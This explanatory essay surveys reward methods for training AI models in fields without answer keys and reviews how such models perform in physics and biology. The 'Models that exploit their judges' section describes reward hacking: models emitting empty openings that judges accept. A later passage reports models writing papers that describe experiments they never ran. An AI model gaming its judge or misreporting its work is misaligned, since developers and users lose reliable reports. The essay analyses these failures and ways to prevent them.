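VeriFree scored higher than the learned verifier in the paper that introduced VeriFree, but lower here. Researchers often get the best results from their own method, so differences of a point or two don't mean much.

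The best single method raised the MMLU-Pro score by 17.8 points. Even exact matching raised it by 14.3, and training on mathematics alone raised it by 13.9. Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison with the larger version of Qwen2.5. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by 11.5 points after training on the mathematics questions alone and by 13.3 after training on all subjects. On SuperGPQA, which is more specialised, it gained 4.9 points from mathematics and 8.8 from all subjects.

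So a model can gain much of the benefit on broad tests without training on the other subjects, but training in a specialised subject seems to add more to its ability in that subject. Part of the shared gain may come from learning to present answers properly, as in the earlier experiments on mathematics training. When Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from their training questions, the model still improved at mathematics, much as Yang's models did.

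Developers can therefore use RLVR in other subjects if they have reference answers. But both tests are multiple choice, so they can't measure whether these rewards help a model with questions that have no agreed answer.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits the judgement of an answer into smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a judge model decide whether a response meets each criterion, and then calculate

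reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has three criteria: the response discusses the likely cause (weight 5), weighs the test results (3) and covers when to seek urgent help (2). A response that gives the right cause and good advice about urgent help, but omits the test results, scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. Another response only states that it has considered the likely cause, the test results and when to seek urgent help. If the judge only checks whether each topic is mentioned, this second response scores 1.0, and training will favour it over the more useful one.

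Better criteria would make this harder. Gunjal and colleagues had models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 specific criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question is about a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The criteria for this question include the formula, the safe dose, the reason for a partial dose and a warning about overcorrection.

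In one version of the method, essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding pitfalls 0.9. The weights for this question add up to 5.3. A response that recommends all 780 units at once could still score 0.38 (2.0 ÷ 5.3) by getting credit for the formula, the patient's data and the severity of his condition. If the other attempts score lower, GRPO makes the dangerous recommendation more likely.

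In a second version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, so it can treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying. This version did better overall. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B scored after different kinds of training on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (SFT) | 20.4 |
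| Judge's mark, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9 |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8 |

Rubrics helped a lot even when the model that wrote them had no reference answer. In another comparison, a model trained with such rubrics from GPT-4o scored 34.2 percent. A model's rubrics can therefore capture enough of what makes a good medical answer to train a weaker model, which is encouraging for fields where experts' time is expensive.

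GPT-4o-mini scored the responses both during training and in the HealthBench test, so part of the improvement may come from learning to write responses that this model scores highly. GPQA has an answer key, so its results avoid that problem, but on GPQA the best rubric method beat a judge without rubrics by only 7 percent in relative terms.

Some details also suggest that the rubrics were far from ideal. Leaving out the criteria about pitfalls made no difference to the HealthBench score, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a response will contain. Leaving out the importance labels raised the score slightly. One of the science questions asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbling of "emulsifiers". The rubric gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do, so a response that questioned the word could score lower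 than one that treated it as real.

For research, the deeper limitation is that a rubric contains only what its writer thought to include. It can reward a sensible experimental design or a fair account of the evidence, but it might have no criterion for a correct explanation that nobody had considered.

### Scores from a second model

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, need neither a reference answer nor a rubric. A second model reads each response, and a token scores higher if the second model finds it more predictable:

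reward for a token = log P(token | question and response so far), according to the second model

In their example, a thoughtful answer has an average surprise of 0.6 per token and an empty one 3.4, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 55 and 3 percent. Because the second model is independent, the first can't raise its score just by becoming more confident in its own mistakes.

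Gorbett and Shirazi's main results are for open-ended requests, not for MMLU-Pro or SuperGPQA. The trained version of Qwen2.5-0.5B beat the untrained one in 71.4 percent of comparisons scored by two judge models, counting a tie as half a win. It beat Alibaba's own instruction-trained version in only 34 percent. Gorbett and Shirazi also claim to match a method that trains on preference data, but their model won only 44 percent of comparisons with it. When they replaced the second model with one that had random weights, the trained model still beat the untrained one 55.8 percent of the time, so a small part of the gain did not come from the second model's knowledge.

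These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that longer training might merely make a model imitate the second model's style. The method could be useful for teaching a weak model to write helpful answers, but it seems poorly suited to discovery. A model trained only on medical books from 1980 would have given a low probability to the claim that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, so the reward would have favoured the accepted explanation, which was wrong.

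### Models that mark proofs

Grading proofs written in ordinary language falls between formal checking and expert judgement. These proofs have no short final answer to compare, but everything a careful reader needs to check them should be on the page. The Chinese company DeepSeek made use of this in DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025.

Experts first marked AI-written proofs. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. DeepSeek then trained a verifier to predict these marks and explain the faults in each proof. Because the verifier could reach the right mark by listing faults that did not exist, the company trained another model to check whether the faults were real.

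The model that wrote proofs then had to grade them. Its reward was a weighted sum of the verifier's grade for the proof (0.76) and the accuracy of the model's self-assessment (0.24). A model that writes a wrong proof scores 0 if it rates the proof as perfect, but 0.24 if it correctly rates the proof as a failure and identifies the fault. Ordinary RLVR gives 0 in both cases, so this reward removes some of the incentive to present a wrong proof as correct.

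As the proofs got harder to mark, DeepSeek had the verifier assess each one many times and trained it further on the combined results, which reduced the need for experts. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

This is good evidence that RLVR can work without answer keys or Lean when a model can learn to judge the reasoning. Training this way would probably help less in biology, where a false belief about a protein can go unnoticed in a well-reasoned argument.

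### Scores from experiments, simulators and forecasts

An experiment can provide a score without anyone knowing the answer in advance. For example, a model could propose molecules, a laboratory could test them, and training could reward the proposals that worked. This is difficult because training needs many attempts.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for about 3,000 steps, generating eight responses to each of 16 questions per step, or about 384,000 responses in all. If a proof checker took ten seconds per response, 100 processors could check that many in about 11 hours. A laboratory that can test 1,000 responses a week would need more than seven years, and at $10 per test it would spend about $3.8 million.

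If each test takes three days and every training step has to wait for its results, 3,000 steps take almost 25 years, however big the laboratory is. Developers could use fewer, larger steps, but the model would have fewer chances to learn from one set of results before proposing the next tests.

Experiments are also noisy. Suppose only 1 percent of the proposals work and the test gives the wrong result 10 percent of the time. For every working proposal that passes, about 11 that don't work will pass too. Running each test three times and taking the majority result would reduce the 11 to about three, but it would triple the cost. So laboratory results can be good for refining a model that already makes promising proposals, but using them to train one from scratch would be very expensive.

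A simulator can give results much faster. For example, a program can estimate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. But the model is then rewarded for a high estimate, and over thousands of attempts it may find molecules that score well only because the estimate is wrong. One compromise is to simulate many candidates, test a few of the best in a laboratory and use the results to correct the simulator.

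In economics and politics, where experiments are often impossible, developers can reward forecasts of events. A common way to score a forecast is

reward = 1 − (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A model that forecasts 70 percent scores 0.79 on average, while one that claims to be certain scores 0.70. The model therefore does best when it reports its real uncertainty, unlike in ordinary RLVR, where a wild guess costs nothing.

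Forecasts of next month's inflation can be checked quickly, but forecasts of a new drug's long-term effects take years to check. Developers can avoid the wait by asking a model about past events that happened after its training text ends, provided that the text doesn't reveal the outcomes. The supply of such questions is limited, though, and many are related, so a hundred questions about the same recession provide fewer than a hundred independent lessons. A model can also forecast well without understanding why things happen, just as Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions while wrongly placing the Earth at the center.

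### Models that exploit their judges

A verifier that makes few mistakes before training can make many more during it, because training rewards whatever passes. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of the wrong answers that contain a certain phrase and 0.5 percent of other wrong answers. If only one wrong answer in 200 contains the phrase, the overall false-pass rate is about 1 percent. But wrong answers with the phrase usually pass, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every response contains it, the false-pass rate is 90 percent, although the verifier hasn't changed.

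*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed when the model began to produce only short openings such as "Thought process:" with no solution, which the judge model accepted. The paper also reports that several widely used judges, including strong general models, would often accept a response that consisted only of such an opening or even a single punctuation mark. These judges were given the reference answer, so a reference answer alone doesn't prevent a model from exploiting the judge.

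Simple grading rules can fail too. In one experiment by Su and colleagues, a response passed if it contained the reference answer anywhere. As they increased the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy in the exam subjects fell from 26.2 to 16.9 percent with this rule, but rose from 30.8 to 35.0 percent with the learned verifier. The model may have learned to mention many possible answers, although Su and colleagues don't show this.

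Developers can make exploitation harder. Zhao and colleagues trained a more robust judge by adding empty openings to its training data as examples of wrong answers. *General-Reasoner* penalises answers that are much longer than the reference. Many researchers also limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. As a further precaution, developers can test the finished model with a different judge. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, changing the judge cut the advantage of chat training by more than half.

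Even with these measures, the model may find another weakness. In mathematics, developers who suspect a judge is wrong can check it against Lean or an answer key. In a field without either, they may need experts to inspect samples throughout training, and a persuasive wrong answer could fool the experts too.

### What the leading laboratories use

The companies with the strongest models have published little about how they reward answers in fields without answer keys. DeepSeek has been more open than most. It explained in its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1 that it had avoided learned reward models when training an early version to reason, because the model could learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Ten months later, it relied on a learned verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. The Chinese company Moonshot also trained a verifier for its Kimi k1.5 model, using about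 800,000 examples for mathematics alone, according to Su and colleagues.

When OpenAI announced its gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad, its researcher Alexander Wei said that progress required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". This suggests that the company was already using some kind of judgement to train a model on proofs. It is also evidence that the success of AI in mathematics doesn't depend entirely on mechanical checks. But OpenAI hasn't published the method, so outsiders can't tell whether it also works for questions in biology or medicine.

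## How models strong in mathematics do in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is the science closest to mathematics, so mathematical skill should carry over there first. A physicist chooses a simplified picture of some part of nature, turns it into equations and works out what follows from them. The last step is mostly mathematics, and a colleague can often check the result, but only experiments can show whether the picture matches nature.

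### Fifty unpublished calculations

Around May 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than he expected, as Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked specialists for more such problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting test of 50 problems, which range from fluid flow to black holes.

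Each answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the published literature. Some contributors used results from their notes, but more often they changed the conditions of a calculation from a recent paper of theirs. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less per problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. The set includes no important open problems, because the organisers advised contributors to publish those instead.

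One problem is to calculate when information starts to come out of a certain kind of black hole in four dimensions. A published paper treats a similar case in five. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, solve them numerically while taking care near the points where they break down, and read off the time. This took Raju, who co-wrote the paper, about a day.

The answers to many problems were formulas, which can take many equivalent forms. The organisers therefore specified values for the quantities involved and asked for a number, which a program can compare with the answer key.

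Five AI agents each tried the problems once with web search and once without. Each agent was a model that could write and run its own code.

| Model | Correct with web search (of 50) | Correct without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost $116 for the whole set, or $2.33 per problem, and Opus cost about twice as much.

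At first Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90 percent of the problems. According to Kagan-Kans, the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and its output attributed the mistakes to the human solutions. The experts rechecked their work and agreed. This implies that roughly one in ten of the specialists' original solutions was wrong. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to recheck that problem.

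Astra missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution involves some play on the wording.

Because the models' results come from one run of 50 problems, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 90 to nearly 100 percent. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the problems may not have been completely new to the models. Still, the result is impressive, and the organisers had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, since one of them works for a competitor.

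A model that is strong in mathematics can also be strong in physics, at least at well-defined calculations, but the test doesn't show that training on mathematics caused the strength in physics. The agents did almost as well without web search, even on problems that rely on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of that literature, which they must have learned from physics texts in training.

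The result also doesn't refute the sceptical argument about training, because these problems have definite answers and OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands like them. It does count against the argument about use, because Astra's answers were nearly always correct even though it had no answer key or feedback. Being able to run code may have helped, since an agent can test a derivation numerically before it answers.

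### Low scores on other physics tests

Other tests had suggested that models were much worse at physics than at mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 32.3 percent on CritPt, which Epoch AI describes as a set of unpublished problems that more than 50 physicists modelled on entry-level research projects. The model scored 47.3 percent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of difficult questions written by academics. Scores like these would fit the view that mathematical ability transfers little to other fields.

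They didn't fit the experience of physicists who used the models, so a team led from Yale University, including the physicist John Sous, checked the tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had professors and younger researchers review answers in their own subfields from six benchmarks. On four of these, including the Humanity's Last Exam questions, they reviewed only the questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. They blamed each apparent mistake on one of three causes:

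- **The benchmark** (194 of 308 cases, or 63 percent): the question was flawed or its answer key was wrong.
- **The marking** (95 cases, or 31 percent): the model's answer was right, but the marking program rejected it.
- **The model** (19 cases, or 6 percent): the question and key were sound, and the model was wrong.

In one marking error, the program gave the model zero for writing the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the key's answer of √6P/18. One flawed CritPt question, about a model of a magnetic material, didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

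The researchers fixed or removed the flawed questions and retested the models. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the three benchmarks for which experts wrote questions specially. CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
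| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The rise on Humanity's Last Exam is the least convincing. The model originally scored 47.3 percent on 202 questions, or about 95.5 correct answers. Removing 86 questions on which it scored nothing would raise its score to 82 percent, because the same 95.5 answers would be out of 116. The removals alone could explain the entire rise. Removing flawed questions is reasonable, but the reviewers didn't look for flaws among the questions the model had got right, so the corrected score is probably too high.

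The CritPt result is harder to dismiss. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 16 challenges left out of the final set, it would have scored about 67 percent on the full 70, twice its original score. The official answers were secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. By those answers, it scored 82.6 percent on the 56 challenges they reviewed, before they changed any of the questions. Most of the difference between the original and later scores therefore seems to come from the answers used for marking, although outsiders can't confirm this without the official ones.

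When revising CMT-Benchmark, the researchers kept 49 of the 50 questions and did not change the marking method. They repaired 29 of the questions, which could have made some easier as well as clearer.

The remaining mistakes were often about whether a principle applied, and the algebra in such answers can be perfect. In one question a projectile explodes, and in all four attempts GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the centre of mass of the fragments' landing points. But the fragments can land at different times, so those points don't describe the system at any one moment. In another question the model overlooked a case in which electrons can't move between sites, which rules out superconductivity. These samples are small, but they suggest that the models' remaining weaknesses in physics are partly in matching mathematics to a situation.

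The audit also matters for RLVR on physics calculations, which depends on accurate answer keys. At least 86 of the 202 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (43 percent) were flawed, and Ansari and colleagues warn that training on flawed questions could reinforce mistakes. The errors in the *TheoPhysEval* solutions suggest that even careful specialists need someone else to check their answer keys.

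### Open problems in physics

Models with near-perfect scores on calculations haven't yet had comparable success on open problems. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents like those that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress in physics and didn't fully solve any of the problems. This is the most direct comparison so far between the two fields, but the researchers don't say how many problems they tried, and the physics problems may have been harder.

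Newer benchmarks try to measure this kind of work. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen so that others could check a proposed solution fairly clearly. This makes the benchmark practical but leaves out questions whose answers are hard to check.

*PHYRD* (2026) asks models to derive published results and to extend theories to new conditions. It cautions that a derivation can produce the right numbers and still be invalid. For example, a model might claim that sin x = x, a standard approximation for small swings of a pendulum. A program that tested only small values would accept the claim, because at x = 0.01 the two sides agree to within one part in 50,000. At x = 2, however, sin x is 0.91, less than half of x.

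### The Standard Model on a lattice

A proof could settle some open problems in physics. Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, worked on one with Astra while he was a visiting researcher at OpenAI. Physicists have tested the Standard Model of particles extremely well, but they usually calculate with it by adding successive small corrections. They have lacked a complete definition of the theory that doesn't depend on such approximations.

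For the strong nuclear force, they can get one by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, of points. The weak force is harder because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. On a lattice with spacing a, the simplest equation for a particle replaces its momentum p with

sin(ap) ÷ a

For small p this is almost equal to p, and it is zero at p = 0, as it should be. But it is also zero at p = π/a, which corresponds to a second particle that doesn't exist in nature. This happens in each of the four dimensions of space and time, so the lattice describes 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one.

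Physicists know how to remove the 15 extra particles while keeping left and right distinct, but the definition is still incomplete because their method doesn't determine a phase for each arrangement of the force fields. The phase is an angle that affects how an arrangement's contribution combines with the others. The phases must vary smoothly and respect the theory's symmetries. Martin Lüscher found a way to choose them for simpler forces that resemble electromagnetism. Craig extended Lüscher's approach to the Standard Model by comparing the lattice with a series of ever finer ones.

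Craig revised his strategy over several rounds with Astra and outside experts before Astra led the final proof. Astra also ran tests that he and his colleagues suggested, including some in Lean. He calls Astra essential but also thanks two lattice specialists for their questions throughout the project. Peter Woit of Columbia University writes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that, as far as he knows, Craig had never written a paper on this subject. If so, Astra helped a skilled physicist work outside his specialty.

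Craig describes the construction as "one of principle, rather than practice", so it doesn't yet help anyone run a simulation. He claims only a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model because he hasn't shown that the theory remains well defined as the lattice spacing shrinks to zero.

Edward Witten, a leading theoretical physicist, soon supported the work. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, Witten (2026) credits Craig with overcoming the difficulties that had stopped earlier researchers. He also describes a variant that another physicist, Hsu, had proposed independently. This variant fills in the force fields between the lattice points and uses the ordinary continuous equations for the particles, so the extra particles never arise. Witten's version also covers a wider range of theories.

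Witten says that a computer could carry out his version in principle, but not with Monte Carlo methods, the random sampling that physicists normally use for lattice calculations. Those methods treat each contribution as a probability, which can't be negative or complex, and here the contributions aren't all positive. Suppose a sum consists of a million contributions of +1 and 999,000 of −1. The total is 1,000, but a random sample of 10,000 contributions has an expected total of only 5, with a typical error of 100, so it would be almost useless for estimating the answer.

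Craig's result is good evidence that a model's mathematical skill can help with research in theoretical physics. But whether his construction meets Lüscher's conditions is a matter of mathematical proof, so someone who accepts AI's success in mathematics can accept this result and still doubt that the skill transfers to sciences without clear verifiable rewards.

### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

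Chandrasekaran's preprint goes further by proposing a theory of how gravity works. The usual way to combine gravity with quantum mechanics is to study small ripples in a fixed spacetime. Physicists expand their calculations in powers of G, the constant that measures the strength of gravity, and eventually encounter infinities they can't remove.

Chandrasekaran starts with a region between two events, without assuming a fixed spacetime. The region is bounded by the light spreading out from the earlier event and the light converging on the later one. He solves some of Einstein's equations on this boundary, which leaves a set of quantities that can vary freely. He then applies quantum mechanics to those quantities and joins neighbouring regions together.

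As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The result is finite, but it becomes infinite if he expands in powers of G before adding everything up. A much simpler calculation behaves in the same way:

∫ dx ÷ (x(1 + gx)), from x = 1 to infinity, = ln(1 + 1/g)

If g is 0.01, the answer is about 4.6. But if we expand in powers of g first, the leading term is the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. An expansion can therefore give infinity even when the answer is finite, so the idea is reasonable, but that doesn't show that Chandrasekaran has found the right theory.

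He also recovers a known formula for the entropy of black holes, a correction to it that another physicist had found by a different method, and an approximate version of Einstein's equations. These results count in the theory's favour, because a serious mistake might well have spoiled them. But Chandrasekaran and Astra knew the answers in advance and could have kept adjusting the argument until it gave them. As Science 2.0 notes, general relativity explained Mercury's orbit after the fact, but it also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, which astronomers confirmed in 1919. Chandrasekaran has no comparable prediction.

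Specialists responded within days, mostly negatively. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London thinks the paper solves none of the serious problems. Woit, who was much kinder about Craig's paper, dismissed this one as worthless and a publicity stunt for OpenAI. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complained that it contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with earlier work. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed, at least by the amount of calculation, which he thinks would once have taken years.

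Some of these people have competing interests. OpenAI employs Chandrasekaran and supplied the computing power, and Xataka points out that Oppenheim supports a rival theory.

According to the Russian technology site iXBT, one critic says the paper assumes a central principle of general relativity, that physical laws don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and never proves that any consistent theory satisfies all its assumptions. The critic also says Chandrasekaran hasn't shown that his way of solving the classical equations leads to a unique quantum theory. This matters because solving the equations before applying quantum mechanics can give a different result from solving them afterwards. Xataka adds that one of the paper's own footnotes describes the step about the existence of states inside the region as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproved.

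Oppenheim also had Claude review the paper, which a different AI model had helped to write, and Claude listed about a dozen problems. Specialists will have to work through the paper themselves. For now, the paper isn't good evidence that AI can find new laws of nature. If the proposal failed, that wouldn't show that AI can't, since people have been proposing unsuccessful theories of quantum gravity for decades.

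### What remains when calculation is cheap

Many physicists now agree that AI has made calculation much easier. Juan Maldacena, another leading theorist, told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI for calculations and literature searches, and that others find it helpful with calculations that used to be too long. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty solutions in *TheoPhysEval*, now gives Astra roughly one of his old papers each day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. He gets his subscription free from OpenAI.

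Chandra and colleagues are less sure how much this will speed up physics. They stress that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into equations. In their experience, agents are also bad at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. They acknowledge that they haven't measured this and that others may find otherwise. Exame reports that Chandrasekaran divides the work similarly, with the scientist choosing the question, setting the physical assumptions and judging whether the answers matter, while the agents develop calculations and revise arguments.

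Choosing the right assumptions can matter more than calculating correctly. To predict how far a ball will travel, a physicist might ignore air resistance, which works well for a heavy metal shot but very badly for a table-tennis ball. A proof checker could confirm every step of the solution without detecting that it is wrong for the table-tennis ball. To catch the error, someone has to know that air resistance affects a light ball more, or find that out by throwing one.

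Faster calculation also speeds up a project less when most of the project is other work. Suppose a project takes ten months, six for calculation and four for choosing the problem and interpreting the results. If calculation becomes instantaneous, the project takes four months, and a physicist can complete two and a half times as many projects in the same period. If the project also needs a five-year experiment, the total falls only from 70 months to 64. AI might help to design a better experiment or make one unnecessary, but faster calculation alone wouldn't do so.

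Quantum gravity is especially hard to test, because its effects are expected at energies about a million billion times higher than those in the most powerful particle collider. Kevin Goldstein, a physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, thinks machines will probably be the best mathematicians and theoretical physicists within five years. But Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that he considers a unified theory highly unlikely in the near future, mainly because physicists can't easily do the experiments.

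His colleague Vishnu Jejjala sees an earlier obstacle, because nobody has stated the requirements for a theory of quantum gravity the way mathematicians state a theorem. He contrasts this with a proof that OpenAI is said to have produced for Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the strong nuclear force. For that proof, the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check each line. The proof reportedly leaves out the "mass gap", the claim that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. The Clay Institute's prize problem requires a proof of the mass gap.

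If Goldstein is right, even a model better than every human theorist might not settle the question, for lack of data. The model would also have to learn to choose physical principles if Jejjala is right, and success at calculation is little evidence that it can. Experiments are much easier in areas such as materials physics, so physicists could find out sooner there whether a model's choices are good.

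## How the same models do in biology, chemistry and medicine

Biologists, chemists and doctors learn nearly everything from experiments, whereas physicists can't yet do the experiments that would test quantum gravity. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, the pseudonymous neuroscientist and blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) doubts that the breakthroughs in mathematics will do much for experimental fields. One reason is that a shortage of proofs almost never holds up research in the biological and social sciences. Another is that scientists need data, which they can never fully trust, while mathematicians can rely on Lean to check a proof. Neuroskeptic expects quick progress in physics and other exact sciences, but doesn't think mathematical skill alone will drive biology forward.

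Theorems seem to be of limited use in biology, chemistry and medicine. Neuroscientists disagree about what causes Alzheimer's disease, for example, and no proof would settle the question. But a model that can prove theorems might also be good at planning experiments or interpreting their results, and the only way to find out is to test it in these fields.

### From exam questions to research tasks

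In December 2025 OpenAI released a benchmark, described in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), that separates questions with definite answers from work closer to research. The Olympiad questions, written by former medallists and national coaches, are about as hard as those in the international student competitions in physics, chemistry and biology. The Research questions are pieces of doctoral-level research problems, marked with detailed rubrics that cover a model's working as well as its conclusion.

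Dataconomy and The Decoder published these scores from the launch:

| Model | Olympiad (percent) | Research (percent) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 25.2 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4 | 17.5 | 54 |
| Grok 4 | 66.2 | 15.9 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | Under 1 | About 11 |

The three newer models all scored at least 50 points lower on Research. That fits the sceptical argument, but the Research questions may just be harder. OpenAI removed some questions that its own models could already answer, so the scores depend partly on how many it removed from each part.

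Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its score from 67.5 to 77.1 percent on Olympiad questions and from 18.2 to 25.2 percent on Research questions. The relative gain was larger on Research (38 percent, compared with 14), so the Research questions probably call for some of the same long reasoning that mathematics does.

Tests from 2026 use larger tasks. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on an AI system for long tasks, includes results on 97 scientific workflows in fields from chemistry to medical imaging. The agents had to carry out each workflow and deliver every file it called for, and one unmet requirement meant failure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each got full marks on 20 of the 97 workflows, or 20.6 percent. An agent that met each requirement 85 percent of the time would complete only about 20 percent of tasks with ten independent requirements. So the agents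 may have done most of the work well, though a scientist would have to find the part that was wrong.

In another test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine leading models 15 open problems in fields including computational chemistry, materials science and plasma physics. According to Inc. Russia, none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and 114 failed a check on scientific integrity. In most cases the model had described work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers free of such faults. But Astra also judged the papers, and scientists agreed with its judgments of their quality only about two-thirds of the time.

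The same model got 49 of 50 physics calculations right in *TheoPhysEval*. The two tests differ in much more than subject, but how easily errors can be detected probably matters a lot. A mistake in a calculation usually produces a wrong number, which can be caught with an answer key, whereas an invented experiment can produce a plausible number, and a reader has to check the model's logs to find out that the experiment was never run.

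Some failures in biology come from a lack of suitable tools rather than a lack of verifiable answers. The computational biologist Laura Luebbert and her team asked several agents to fetch genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. The results were easy to check, but even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build reliable datasets. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, without more training, once the team gave the agents a conventional program for querying the database.

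### Predicting what an experiment will show

Predicting the result of an unpublished experiment is a good test of whether a model understands a field, because the model can't look up the answer. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues gave neuroscientists and language models two versions of the abstract of a recent neuroscience paper, one with altered results. The models picked the real version 81 percent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

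These models, such as Llama 2, came out before reasoning models and were poor at mathematics. They probably did well because they were trained on far more neuroscience than any person could read. So a model doesn't need to be good at mathematics to be good at this kind of prediction. But the task was fairly easy in one respect, because a model could sometimes identify the false abstract from how badly its parts fitted together.

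Scale AI's *SciPredict* removes that clue for many of its questions. Experts took experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from papers first published after March 2025 and separated the set-up from the outcome. The model has to choose among several outcomes, describe the outcome in its own words or give a number within a range the experts accept. The researchers can supply or withhold the relevant background knowledge, which helps to distinguish ignorance from bad reasoning.

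The models were right in 14 to 26 percent of cases, and human experts in about 20 percent. The best models did slightly better than the experts, but the experts had a better idea of when they were right. The experts' accuracy was about 5 percent on experiments they considered unpredictable and about 80 percent on those they considered predictable. The models were right about 20 percent of the time however confident they were.

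Knowing which predictions are reliable matters more to a laboratory than the average score. A biologist with 100 possible experiments could skip the ones whose outcomes an expert can reliably predict. With a model that is equally accurate but whose confidence doesn't indicate when it is right, the biologist would have to run all 100. We would expect this if the version of the sceptical argument about use were correct, since the model gives right answers but users can't pick them out.

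### Why an experiment is a weaker check than a proof

Even a completed biology experiment is less conclusive than Lean's check of a proof. Suppose one in ten of the hypotheses that a laboratory tests is true. Its experiments detect 80 percent of the true hypotheses and, by chance, give positive results for 5 percent of the false ones. By the earlier formula for false passes, only 64 percent of the positive results would be correct, even if everyone did the work perfectly. If the laboratory kept only the hypotheses that tested positive twice, about 97 percent of those would be true.

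Repeating a study doesn't help when something other than the supposed cause produces the result every time. For years, studies found that women who took hormones after the menopause had less heart disease. But these women tended to be healthier and better off to begin with. In 2002, a large randomised trial found that the hormones didn't protect the heart. A model rewarded for agreeing with the earlier studies would have learned the wrong answer, even though those studies agreed with each other.

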